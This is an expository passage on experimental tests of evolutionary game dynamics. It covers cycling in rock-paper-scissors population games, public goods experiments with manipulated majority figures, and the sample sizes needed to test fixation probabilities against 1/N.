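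When defection appeared to be the most common choice, staying out soon became the most common. When most people appeared to stay out, cooperation became the most common choice, and when most appeared to cooperate, people turned to defection. On average, cooperation persisted at a substantial level, whereas it usually falls to almost zero in ordinary public goods experiments.

The false figures let the experimenters reproduce the start of a takeover without waiting for a group to become nearly homogeneous. But all the participants saw the same figures and could respond at once, so the experiment tests whether people respond to each majority as predicted, not how often one person's choice would spread through the group.

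### Rock-paper-scissors for money

Economists have also paid people to play rock-paper-scissors in groups. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014) had each of eight participants play continuously against the whole group. A colour-coded map on the screen showed which choices were currently profitable. When players could change their choices only gradually, the group's proportions followed clear cycles whose size, speed and direction matched standard models of learning. When players could change instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. When players chose simultaneously in separate rounds, the cycles were weak or absent.

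The players' average choices over time were fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, so the averages alone would not have shown the cycling. A second prediction, the average over the cycle that learners would follow in an unstable game, accounted for some regularities that the equilibrium did not.

Separate rounds can produce cycles too, if the experiment is long enough to detect them. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, put 360 students into 60 groups of six for 300 rounds, with new random pairs in each round. A tie paid 1, a loss paid 0, and the payoff for a win varied between groups. Converting these payoffs to the form used earlier, in which a win adds 1 and a loss subtracts s, shows what the replicator equation predicts for an infinite population:

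| Payoff for a win | Loss s, relative to a win | Prediction for an infinite population |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | Spirals outwards |
| 2 | 1 | Closed orbits |
| 4 | 0.33 | Spirals inwards |
| 9 | 0.13 | Spirals inwards |
| 100 | 0.01 | Spirals inwards |

The groups cycled persistently in the same direction under all five payoffs, although a full cycle took tens of rounds and was visible only through careful averaging. The persistent cycling in the three cases where the model predicts an inward spiral doesn't refute the model, because chance can keep an oscillation going in a group of six, as in Mobilia's simulations of finite populations.

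Wang, Xu and Zhou explain the cycles without assuming that players copy successful strategies. In their model, a player's probability of repeating or changing a choice depends only on whether the last round was a win, a loss or a tie. With these probabilities taken from the data, the model had no parameters left to adjust, and it reproduced the speed of the cycles.

Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015), in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, compared three versions of the game. In all three, the Nash equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time, but whether this equal mixture is evolutionarily stable depends on the sizes of wins and losses. Behaviour was far from the equal mixture when it was unstable, as evolutionary models predict and the equilibrium alone does not. This distance is not enough to establish a cycle, because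 it would be large whether a group went round in one direction or moved back and forth.

If these groups cycled at all, they oscillated, and none went through a succession of takeovers. Six people choosing at random would all make the same choice about once in 243 rounds, or roughly once per group in the 300 rounds. The next round would break up the match, whereas in the fixation models it would last until the next takeover.

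In Reichenbach and colleagues' model, the extinction time for the balanced game is 0.62 × N, or about four rounds' worth of changes for six players. The formula is meant for large populations, so it is only a rough guide here, but it suggests that people who could only copy one another would soon lose one of the three choices. The students still had all three after 300 rounds because anyone could return to an abandoned choice at any time, which corresponds to a very high mutation rate in the models.

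### Testing the fixation probabilities themselves

These studies test the directions of the arrows better than any other part of the theory. The bacterial contests measured them directly, and Semmann and colleagues measured people's responses to three apparent majorities. The experiments with flasks and engineered strains also confirm that a finite population can lose types and get stuck, even when its three strains form a loop. Liao and colleagues' plate experiments and the rock-paper-scissors experiments test what happens when several strategies are present at once, which the arrows do not describe.

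None of the studies measured the chance that a single newcomer takes over, or compared it with 1/N. None followed a population through a complete loop of takeovers, from which one could calculate time shares and net flow. The studies also include no counterpart to the loop of ALLD, TFT and ALLC that much of the theory focuses on.

The bacterial populations are too large to test whether a strain's fixation probability exceeds 1/N, the probability for a neutral mutant. In a flask with a billion cells, 1/N is one in a billion, so a strain could have a chance far above that and still fail to take over in every experiment anyone could run. The human groups are small enough, but the players did not have to copy one another, and new choices appeared constantly.

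A direct test would need many small groups in which people could only copy one another, each starting with a single newcomer. The test needs more groups when the newcomer's fixation probability is closer to that of a neutral newcomer. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma with 20 players and β = 0.1, a lone defector takes over cooperators with probability 0.121, compared with 0.05 for a neutral newcomer. About 100 groups, or 2,000 people, would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. TFT takes over defectors in a population of 100 with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral newcomer, so the same test would take more than 9,000 groups, or over 900,000 people.
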